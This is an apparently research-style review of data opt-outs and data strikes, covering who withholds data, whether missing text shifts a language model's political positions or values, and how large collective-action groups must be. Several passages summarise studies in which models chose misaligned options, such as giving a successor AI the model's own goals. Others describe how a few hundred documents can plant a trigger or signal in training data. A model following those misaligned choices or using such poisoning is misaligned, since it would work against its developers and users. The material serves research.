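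Health records give better evidence of who refuses. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential records used for research and planning. In May 2021 the government announced a new national database of patient records held by doctors, and campaigners urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that 1.34 million people did so in June, which raised the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%.

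The campaign also changed who opted out. The opt-out rate was highest among people in their seventies before the campaign (4.04%) and among people in their thirties afterwards (6.37%). Women opted out more often than men (5.53% against 4.41%), and local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. The characteristics of people who already refuse may therefore not predict well who will join a campaign.

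So few people refused that these differences hardly changed the overall mix of patients. People in their thirties were 14.8% of all patients and, by the selection formula, 14.6% of those whose records remained available. Age is also easy to correct for, because researchers know how many people of each age live in England.

A difference that nobody recorded is a harder problem. Tazare and colleagues give the example of a study of anxiety and a rare cancer. If people with either condition are more likely to opt out, the remaining records could show a link between the two even if none exists. Researchers can't check for this because they would need the records that patients withheld.

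An earlier analysis, *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), found that 4.61% of Black hospital outpatients had opted out, compared with 2.87% of white and 1.91% of Asian outpatients. Opt-outs were less common in the most deprived areas, whereas Tazare and colleagues later found no clear pattern by deprivation. At some surgeries with thousands of patients, more than 90% were recorded as having opted out, which Piel and colleagues considered very unlikely to reflect individual requests.

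How an organisation asks for consent also affects who remains. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of health records. In the only study that tried both methods, 21% of people agreed under opt-in and 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. People who opted in were more often male, better educated and richer than those who didn't. The review concludes that opt-out systems produce less bias, though only two of its studies had used one.

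This is roughly the reverse of the pattern among websites, where better-resourced organisations refuse more. The comparison isn't exact, because people who ignore a request to opt in are counted as refusing, while website owners who do nothing are counted as consenting. But it is a reason not to assume that chatbot users who refuse resemble newspapers that refuse.

The default can also affect some people more than others. In an experiment in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, people who were asked to put a price on their Facebook data valued it 22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. Some groups cared less about privacy on average and were more easily swayed by how the researchers put the question. A company that chooses the wording that yields the most data may therefore get a less representative sample.

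Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for records of what people do. *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* reports a German telephone survey in which 22.6% of respondents opposed sharing their electronic health records for research. That is more than four times the English opt-out rate, although the two countries' health systems differ, as do the questions people were asked.

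Many chatbot users don't know there is anything to refuse. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that companies may train on conversations, CyberInsider reports. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it advertises its own chatbot as private. No developer seems to have published how many users opt out, let alone their age, sex, income or country.

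### Languages and groups without data

The studies of news outlets rely on ratings that mostly cover English-language sources, and FineWeb contains only English. These studies therefore can't show whether reliable outlets in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili refuse more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's list of popular websites also includes too few Chinese ones, because few people in China use Chrome.

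Lawenda's survey of five European countries counted signals but did not rate what the sites published. He points out that the defaults of a few platforms affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains available for training. Online shops write most of the text that Shoptet's default covers. Removing that text may therefore affect a model's knowledge of Czech products more than its knowledge of Czech politics, but nobody has measured either effect.

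Within any language, researchers can learn almost nothing from the data about who wrote the material. A robots.txt file doesn't record the age or wealth of the people behind a site, or whether they are religious or belong to a minority. Researchers could list sites by and for particular communities and count the tokens from those sites in successive crawls. This would at least show whether a community's own sites were disappearing, but it would miss people who write mainly on large platforms.

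Unlike these researchers, organisers of a data strike can survey members before anyone withdraws, asking who they are and how much they have published. This information is very hard to reconstruct from a dataset once the members' material is gone.

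## Judging whether withheld data changes a model's values and behaviour

Opt-outs have changed whose material remains in some training datasets. That change alone doesn't show whether a model trained on the remaining text takes different political positions, treats some people worse or gives different advice.

### The missing experiment

The most direct evidence would come from comparing two models that have the same design, size and training recipe and differ only in their training text. Researchers would train one on everything available before a withdrawal and the other on what remained afterwards, then compare their answers to questions about contested subjects, such as migration or policing. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who measured the changes in FineWeb, left the effects on fairness, accuracy and political neutrality to future research.

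Two experiments came close to testing whether withheld data changes a model's values and behaviour. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without data from the sites that had opted out, but tested only the models' knowledge. The Norwegian study by de la Rosa and colleagues included a measure of behaviour, which they called "fairness and truthfulness". The fairness questions tested for bias about race, religion, gender, age and other characteristics, and the truthfulness questions tested whether a model would repeat common misconceptions.

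Of the two Norwegian models trained from scratch, the one whose training data included publishers' books and newspapers ranked higher on this measure. Of the two models built on Mistral 7B, the one with publishers' material ranked higher according to the paper's text but lower according to its table. The ranking also combines bias with truthfulness and doesn't show how large the differences were. At most, the study is weak evidence that withholding data could make a model behave worse.

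Comparing chatbots released before and after 2023, when publishers began to block AI crawlers in large numbers, would not show whether withheld data changed the models' values and behaviour, because developers changed almost everything else about their models in those years. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem because it compares models from different parts of the world. A model's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules its developer applies, and outsiders can't easily separate the effects of these factors.

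The remaining evidence is indirect. Withheld data could affect a model's behaviour through pretraining, post-training or retrieval, and researchers have mostly studied these routes separately.

### Political text in pretraining

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found that language models reflected the political biases of their training text. These biases also affected how the models did tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

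In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the same link in three newer open models, including Olmo 3. They sampled documents from each model's training data and used other AI models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data.

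The researchers measured the models' own positions using 239 statements from European voting advice tools, such as a proposal for at least three days of free childcare a week. They presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version. They then grouped the statements into eight policy issues and compared each model's positions with the balance of support and opposition in its training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

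This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably have matched another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the positions. But their results suggest that ordinary differences in how developers collect and filter web text don't change its overall political direction, and withdrawals may not change it either.

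The study also counts both impartial election reports and recipes as neutral, so its categories don't separately show the loss of impartial reporting, which may be the most important kind of withdrawal. Politically neutral outlets refuse AI crawlers most often. If those outlets disappeared from the training data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text would stay the same, but the model would have fewer examples of impartial reporting to learn from.

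The ratio would change if left-leaning and right-leaning sources refused at different rates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the share of news outlets that ban GPTBot at 19.6% on the left and 4.1% on the right. As a rough illustration, if political documents disappeared from Olmo 3's data at those rates, the ratio would fall from 1.77 to 1.48. The text would still lean left, but less. Some people would call that a distortion and others an improvement, and Ceron and colleagues don't treat equal numbers as the goal.

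### State media in pretraining

Experiments with state propaganda give better evidence of cause and effect. The Chinese government scripts some news articles and directs newspapers to publish them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, on up to 64,000 of these articles. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English-language post-training.

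The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. A copy of the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how far the answers shifted. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

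Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, and the articles were added at the end of its training, so 6,400 documents would probably have much less effect on a model trained on plenty of Chinese text. To find out how much state material training data normally contains, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with material that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching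 documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied so much of the text.

Commercial models behaved as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. In a test of 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language if the country had less press freedom. That result is only a correlation, and the researchers base their conclusion on all of their studies together.

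China's government both floods the media with its own material and censors criticism. The training experiment tested only the effect of adding state material. When independent news outlets withdraw from training data, the effect is closer to censorship, because criticism disappears without anyone adding propaganda. The experiment doesn't show how much losing that criticism would change a model on its own.

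Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured such a withdrawal. They searched FineWeb for pages from media that governments own, fund or control, and separated editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, from state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Among the English pages, the state-controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump began in late 2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of state-controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to opt-outs, although changes in Common Crawl's sampling may also have contributed.

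The 93% figure mostly reflects a fall in the share of English pages from independent broadcasters like the BBC. State-controlled news makes up only slightly more of English training text than before. State media of both kinds supplied just 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying those totals by each kind's share shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%.

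The labels also need care because Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings count the American government's Voice of America as state-controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the state-controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

State media makes up a far larger share of the training text in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. A few independent Belarusian publishers could change the available political text much more by withdrawing than the same number of English-language publishers would.

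### Text about AI

The most carefully controlled evidence on how pretraining data affects behaviour concerns what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team replaced them by repeating other documents.

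The other two versions kept the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving badly in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two options each, one of them misaligned. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

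| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing one subject from the text clearly changed the model's choices, but adding good examples changed them much more. The bad examples had a small effect, and only in the kinds of situation they described.

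In the test, the models only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. The team also trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The fall from 45% to 9% is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that rigorous filtering can also leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. But such a filter screens every site for the subject, whereas an opt-out covers one site and misses copies elsewhere, so much of the withdrawn material can still reach the model.

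### Comparing the doses

The table compares these experiments with the changes researchers have measured in real training data. Opt-outs explain only part of the last two changes.

| Change in the text | Size of the change | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI removed (Tice and colleagues) | 9.3% of pretraining data | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% |
| Good examples of AI behaviour added (Tice and colleagues) | About 1% of tokens | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% |
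| Scripted Chinese news added (Waight and colleagues) | 6,400 documents at the end of training | More favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons |
| Opted-out sites removed (Fan and colleagues) | 8% of tokens | Not tested |
| Highly factual news outlets in FineWeb, 2020 to 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | From 0.46% to 0.26% of tokens | Not tested |
| Independent state-funded media in FineWeb, 2013 to 2025 (Li and colleagues) | From about 0.22% to 0.01% of English pages | Not tested |

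Opt-outs removed nearly as much text as the filter for documents about AI, but they removed a little text on many subjects, while the filter removed almost everything on one. The loss of highly factual news was 0.2% of tokens, about a fifth of the amount of synthetic text that Tice and colleagues added. Their synthetic documents also repeated one message thousands of times, unlike a mixed group of newspapers.

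The withdrawals so far have probably done little to change a large English model's values through pretraining. A noticeable effect is more likely where a few sources supply most of the text on a subject, as with Chinese politics, or in a language, as with Uyghur.

Nobody knows how the amount of text needed to change a model's values grows with the size of the training dataset, which makes these comparisons less reliable. Tice and colleagues list this question as unresolved. Planting a trigger takes a nearly constant number of documents regardless of dataset size, but this may not hold for values, because ordinary text constantly expresses them.

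The timing of training data matters as well as its quantity. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many good examples throughout. A developer's choice of data for the final stages could therefore easily outweigh the effect of publishers withholding data from the much larger web collection.

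### Who supplies the chats and ratings

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so each contribution can count for more. Tice and colleagues post-trained on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer. One of those pairs makes up almost forty times as large a share of the 270,000 as one person's million tokens do of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set. *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small number of politically biased examples in post-training can shift a model's positions, including on topics the examples didn't cover.

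If people who care about privacy opt out more often than others, the ratings will underrepresent their preferences. Suppose that 100 users compare two answers to a question about reading a partner's messages. Fifty-five prefer the answer that mentions the partner's right to privacy, and 45 prefer the one that simply gives instructions. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second have opted out of training, the developer sees 33 votes for the privacy answer and 36 for the instructions. It would then train the model towards the answer that only a minority of users preferred.

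These numbers are invented, and the result depends on a narrow majority. If 70 users had preferred the privacy answer, it would still have won by 42 votes to 24. Without figures on who opts out, nobody outside the companies can calculate the real effect.

Developers may also depend little on users for this material, because they have paid-for and synthetic data too. The values of the people a developer pays to write and rate answers, or of the AI models it uses instead, could therefore matter more than the values of users who opt out.

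Ceron and colleagues' figures support this. In the example answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, although only 2.6% of the documents leaned either way. The developer's choice of post-training data made a much larger difference than the refusals in the GPTBot illustration, which moved the pretraining ratio only from 1.77 to 1.48.

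### How far post-training overrides pretraining

Post-training weakens the effects of pretraining but doesn't remove them. Tice and colleagues put all four versions of their model through the same post-training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version with ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the shift in favour of the Chinese government also survived post-training, though the post-training was in English and had little to do with Chinese politics.

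Olmo 3's political positions were similarly persistent. Ceron and colleagues found that the model leaned the same way on each issue before and after post-training, which mostly made its positions firmer.

In one comparison, however, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. If so, a withdrawal that leaves more bad text in the pretraining data won't necessarily produce a worse-behaved chatbot.

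Commercial post-training is also more elaborate than the post-training in these experiments. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and their safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous requests from users, not with an AI pursuing its own goals. A large company could probably override more of what its model learned in pretraining, but nobody has shown how much more.

### Weaker sources in chatbot answers

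Withholding data can change a chatbot's answers fastest through retrieval, which needs no new training. In the survey by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 40% to 50% of reputable news sites banned ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. A chatbot that obeyed these bans would have a less reputable selection of sources.

However, many of the bans have no such effect. ChatGPT-User no longer checks robots.txt, some chatbots get the blocked pages from search engines, and Perplexity has apparently made up for some of its loss by using other reliable outlets.

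False answers in an audit do not by themselves show that blocking made a model less accurate. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, prompted 11 leading models with known false claims and found false information in 28% of their responses. A chatbot might repeat a false claim because better sources block its access, because it tends to agree with its users, or because it searches badly. To isolate the effect of blocking, auditors would have to ask a model the same questions with and without giving it access to the blocked sites.

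Li and colleagues varied the sources given to models in a controlled way, though not to study blocking. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. They asked about Crimea, for example, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Before answering, the models received passages from Wikipedia, from state media or from neither.

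State media made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 comparisons and more in only two. Passages from Wikipedia increased agreement in seven of eight comparisons. Li and colleagues call this measure factuality, but it favours Wikipedia passages because the answers counted as correct also come from Wikipedia.

Their other finding doesn't have this problem. When a model was given only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, its answers varied more between languages than when it was given passages from all the countries with a claim. People asking in Russian and Ukrainian were then more likely to get opposite answers. A chatbot could be in this position if independent outlets in a language blocked it and the state's outlets didn't. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising a one-sided source.

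### What developers can correct

When data is withheld, developers can change the remaining mix of text by reweighting sources and buying licences. They can also start from written principles. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of rules, and the developer trains it on the results. A developer that states the intended values this way depends less on the average opinion of the web.

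*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that such corrections could require little data. The late addition that brought misaligned choices down to 15.2% took about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a thousandth of what a commercial model trains on. The models with added good examples were slightly less capable, scoring 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests.

Developers can also remove text they consider harmful. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian-language text by topic to reduce state propaganda. They were responding to a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that the French government exposed in 2024. The network published 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers. Unless developers act, their training data will be shaped both by publishers withholding text and by others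 flooding the web with it.

But removing bad text can backfire. Tice and colleagues cite studies, including *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that toxic text in pretraining can make the finished model safer. They suggest the same explanation for their own result, that a model needs some examples of bad output to learn what to avoid. In their experiment, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but good examples worked better.

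This evidence is discouraging for people who withhold data because they object to a model's values. A developer that notices a shift can probably reverse it without the missing authors' writing, but it will do so according to its own idea of the right balance. Filtering out propaganda for a war of aggression is easy to defend, but the same technique could remove the arguments of a peaceful opposition party. Corrections also work only on differences that the developer has measured. A company may test its model for left-right political bias in English but never check how it describes a religious minority in Hungarian.

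### A decisive test

The cheapest first step would be to test the values of existing matched models. Fan and colleagues' models would work if the team has kept them, but they have only 1.5 billion parameters. Small models that haven't gone through post-training often give inconsistent or unusable answers to political questions, so finding no difference between them would be only weak evidence that withholding data leaves a model's values unchanged.

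A proper experiment would start with one web archive and train models on five versions of it, all for the same number of tokens.

| Version | Text removed | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The starting point |
| Withdrawal | Every page from sites that had opted out by a given date | The total effect of the refusals |
| Random | The same amount, chosen at random | The effect of having less varied text of any kind |
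| Same subjects | The same amount on each subject, from sites that had not opted out | Whether it matters which publishers leave |
| Corrected | The same as in the withdrawal version, with the remaining sources reweighted | Whether a developer can undo the effect |

The comparison between the withdrawal and same-subjects versions is the most important. If reliable newspapers opt out, the model is trained on less news, and the news that remains is less reliable on average. Only this comparison separates the effects of those two changes.

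Researchers would need to train each version of the model several times from different random starting points, because scores vary between runs. If scores for the same version had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, then with three runs of each version, the difference between the two versions' average scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The researchers couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 4 or 5 points.

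Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, so 15 similar runs would take about 300,000. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by the estimate for Olmo 3, they would cost about $600,000. A company or government institute could easily afford this, but few university groups could. Researchers could save money by training one shared model most of the way and varying only the data used in the last part of training, but this might exaggerate the effect of text that comes late.

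All the models would then go through the same post-training, with tests before and after. The tests should cover political positions, bias against particular groups, readiness to repeat false claims and favourability towards governments in several languages. The researchers should pay particular attention to resistance to false claims, because Fan and colleagues' compliant model did worse on questions designed to mislead it. They should choose the tests, and the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing any results.

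Numerical tests can't show whether people think a model represents them fairly. Researchers should therefore also ask people from the groups that withheld their data, and from groups that didn't, to compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

To cover retrieval, the researchers could test each model with two search indexes, one with the blocked sites and one without. If the answers changed only when the sites were missing from the index, a publisher who wanted to affect what chatbots say would do better to block search than training. The whole experiment should also be run in a smaller language, where the same number of refusals removes a larger share of the text. An effect in Norwegian or Czech but not in English would mean that reassuring results from English models don't apply to most of the world's languages.

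## Working out how many people must take part

Anyone organising a data strike needs to estimate its critical mass, the smallest share of the population that must take part for the collective to reach its goal. That share depends mostly on what the participants do. A fraction of a percent can be enough if they all alter their data in the same way, but withholding data may require a third of the population or more.

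Most of the theory is about altering data rather than withholding it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups who coordinate changes to their own data so that a model trained on it serves them better. Their theoretical model has three steps.

1. A share of the population agrees on a change. On a job platform, for example, freelancers might all insert the same unusual symbol into their résumés.
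2. The firm trains its model on a mixture of the members' altered data and everyone else's ordinary data.
3. The group's success is the share of new cases in which the trained model does what the group wanted.

A group may want to plant a signal or erase one. Planting a signal teaches the model to connect it with a chosen label. For example, the model could learn to classify any résumé containing a certain symbol as a web developer's. Erasing a signal teaches the model to ignore it. Video makers, for instance, might want a platform to stop considering a video's length when rating its quality.

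### A rare signal and a common one

For planting, Hardt and colleagues prove a minimum level of success. If the firm learns as well as its data allows, the formula is:

```
S ≥ 1 - ((1 - a) / a) × q × d
```

- `S` is the group's success, from 0 to 1.
- `a` is the group's share of the population.
- `q` is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- `d` measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal points to some other label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's chosen label, so 1 is the worst case.

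Hardt and colleagues also give a version for firms that learn imperfectly, which they corrected in August 2024. The correction doesn't affect the formula above.

Suppose the platform has 100,000 freelancers and the group wants to succeed 90% of the time.

| Signal | `q` | `d` | Share needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual symbol | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Common phrase | 5% | 1 | 33.3% | 33,333 |
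| Common phrase, chosen label already fairly likely | 5% | 0.2 | 9.1% | 9,091 |

In the first two rows, the group's résumés outnumber other résumés with the same signal by ten to one. Reaching that ratio takes 100 people if only ten others use the symbol, but a third of the platform if thousands use the phrase. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so a smaller group may also succeed.

The calculation assumes that members can change both the text and the label of their data, but freelancers often can't change the label. If members can change just the text, only those whose data already has the chosen label add the signal, so the group has to be larger. If every kind of résumé had at least a 10% chance of carrying the chosen label, a group using the unusual symbol would need 0.9% of the population instead of 0.1%.

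Erasing usually takes many more people, because the model still learns from everyone else's data what the group wants it to ignore. Members leave their videos unchanged and give each one the most common label among videos that match it in everything but length. If knowing the length changes the probability of a label by 5 percentage points on average, the formula for erasing guarantees 90% success only when half the population joins. If the average change is 1 point, about 17% of the population must join. Members also have to pool their data first to find out which labels are most common.

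### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with up to ten IT skills. In the group's résumés, they inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words. When they also changed those résumés' labels, the group controlled the model's output almost perfectly with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

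When the group changed only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label. That was about 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers, the most common label. Even then, the model reliably included the chosen label among its tags but didn't reliably rank it first. The spacing between dashes hardly mattered. Longer training made the group more successful, so a firm that trains its model well can be easier to influence.

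In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether a group of fans could get a streaming service to recommend a new song. They used a model from the streaming company Deezer and a million Spotify playlists. Each fan added the song to one playlist, and the groups controlled between 0.001% and 2% of the playlists.

Where the fans put the song made a large difference. Placing it at the same position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. Small groups did best by placing it directly after the least popular song in each playlist, where few other playlists gave the model competing evidence about what should come next. A group with about 0.025% of playlists got the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its size would suggest, though that is still only about 0.6% of playlists. Larger groups did better by placing the song before popular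 ones, and a group with 2% of playlists got it recommended for about 20%.

The first method requires knowing which songs are rare across the whole service. The researchers showed that a group could estimate this from public streaming counts. With those estimates, a group controlling 1% of playlists achieved over 85% of what it could have with full information, and a group controlling 0.1% achieved about half.

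Neither experiment resembles a data strike, because the freelancers and fans want the service to keep working and the recommendations for other songs barely changed. A group that can get a song recommended with little effort may not be able to harm the company.

### Mistakes, missing information and rivals

These results assume that every member follows the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as inserting the wrong symbol. When the group made up 0.5% of the population, mistakes in both the symbol and the label cut success from nearly 100% to below 60%. Mistakes in the symbol alone reduced it much less.

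A group of 0.25% of the population in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group had more members who made no mistakes, 0.3% of the population compared with 0.225%. Its careless members therefore made the group less effective than it would have been without them, presumably because they taught the model to connect similar symbols with other labels. An organiser with little time may do better to train existing members than to recruit new ones.

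A second group can cause the same problem. *Sync or Sink* extends the formula to cover this case. Under the extended formula, if two groups of equal size use the same signal for different labels, neither is guaranteed any success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups each succeeded almost every time when acting alone, but their success rates fell to about 25% when they acted at the same time.

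Groups can clash by accident. In one test, the groups chose different symbols and labels, but the software that splits text into tokens treated both symbols as the same. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With a different pair of symbols, the groups slightly helped each other. Members could hardly have predicted either result without access to the model.

Organisers also don't know the values to put into the formula. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, showed how a group can estimate them from its members' pooled data before anyone takes a risk. They simulated a car-rating platform with a million users, where a group wanted certain SUVs rated "Poor". The group needed about 10% of users to be confident of success, though just under 5% was enough in practice. Preventing an "Excellent" rating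 took about 3%.

The number of members matters here as well as their share, because pooled data from 50,000 people gives a more accurate estimate of a population than data from 500. But the method assumes that members resemble everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their pooled data would give a misleading picture of the platform.

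### What carries over to large language models

None of these studies tested a large language model, but the main result about rare signals seems to carry over. The backdoor experiment, in which 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the dataset, fits the formula well. If no ordinary text contains the trigger phrase, `q` is zero and so is the required share. The only remaining requirement is enough examples for a real model to learn the connection. Authors also have an advantage over freelancers, because whoever writes a document controls both the signal and the words that the model learns to predict after it.

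These percentages don't apply to very large training datasets. In the résumé experiment, 0.5% was 125 documents, but 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would be 50 billion tokens. The experiment is closer to post-training, which uses far less data. The results on erasing are even harder to apply to chatbots, which have no short list of labels for a group to change.

Clashes between groups could well occur in large models, which also split text into tokens. Karan and colleagues expect similar effects in these models but leave testing this to future research.

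All these strategies also depend on the firm training on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) proposes a method for image classifiers that does not. Members of a group pool their queries to build a copy of the firm's model, then use the copy to find small changes to their own pictures that make the firm's model classify those pictures correctly. This can help people a system serves badly, but it puts no pressure on a developer that wants new training data.

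Unlike altering data, withholding it can work only by leaving the firm short of data if the people who withdraw are a random sample. For a 10-trillion-token dataset, the two versions of the scaling law used earlier imply that 34% to 48% of the text would have to disappear to raise the loss by 0.01 nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% would then give it 49.5%.

A strike needs far fewer people if it concentrates on one subject. If 2,000 specialists write nearly everything about a rare disease, 1,000 of them can withhold about half of that writing, even though they are a tiny share of all writers. But the developer loses little if the other 1,000 have written down the same facts.

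### When other people's data reveals the same thing

Economists call this kind of problem a data externality, meaning that one person's decision to share data affects people who had no say in it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how these externalities can push the price of personal data towards zero.

In their example, a platform wants to predict the behaviour of two similar users, and complete information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 0.5 and the second values hers at 2, so only the first should sell her data.

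Suppose the correlation between the users is 0.9. By the standard formula, either user's data reveals 81% (0.9 squared) of what the platform could learn about the other. Once one of them has sold their data, the other can protect only the remaining 19%.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her privacy | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share revealed by the other user's data | 81% | 81% |
| Lowest price she would accept for her own data | 0.095 | 0.38 |

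The platform can buy both users' data for 0.475 in total, although the data is worth 2 to the platform. The second user accepts 0.38 for privacy she valued at 2, because refusing would no longer protect much of it. In the paper's own version, the correlation is close to 1 and both prices fall to about zero.

Low prices therefore don't show that people care little about their data. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They suggest sending data through an intermediary that removes whatever it reveals about other people.

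The paper is about predicting individuals, but the same reasoning applies to chatbot training text that has close substitutes. If four newspapers have published the same facts, each has a reason to sell first because it can expect the others to sell.

### Benefiting without joining

Even when a strike could work, each person may prefer to leave it to others. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this free-rider problem with a model based on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. Joining costs each member `c`, and people who stay out still enjoy a share `g` of the benefits. Joining is worthwhile only if:

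```
S > c / (1 - g)
```

Suppose that complete success is worth 1 to each person and that each person who joins loses 0.05 by doing so. If people who don't join still get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group's success reaches 0.1. If they get 90%, it has to reach 0.5. At 95% or more, joining is never worthwhile, however large the group becomes.

A data strike for a change of policy is close to this last case. If a developer agrees to stop training on private chats, it will probably stop for everyone, including people who never joined the strike. Where outsiders get less than members, the group can keep growing by itself once it passes the threshold, but someone has to persuade or pay the first members to join. A platform that opts out thousands of sites at once avoids this problem, because its customers don't have to decide anything.

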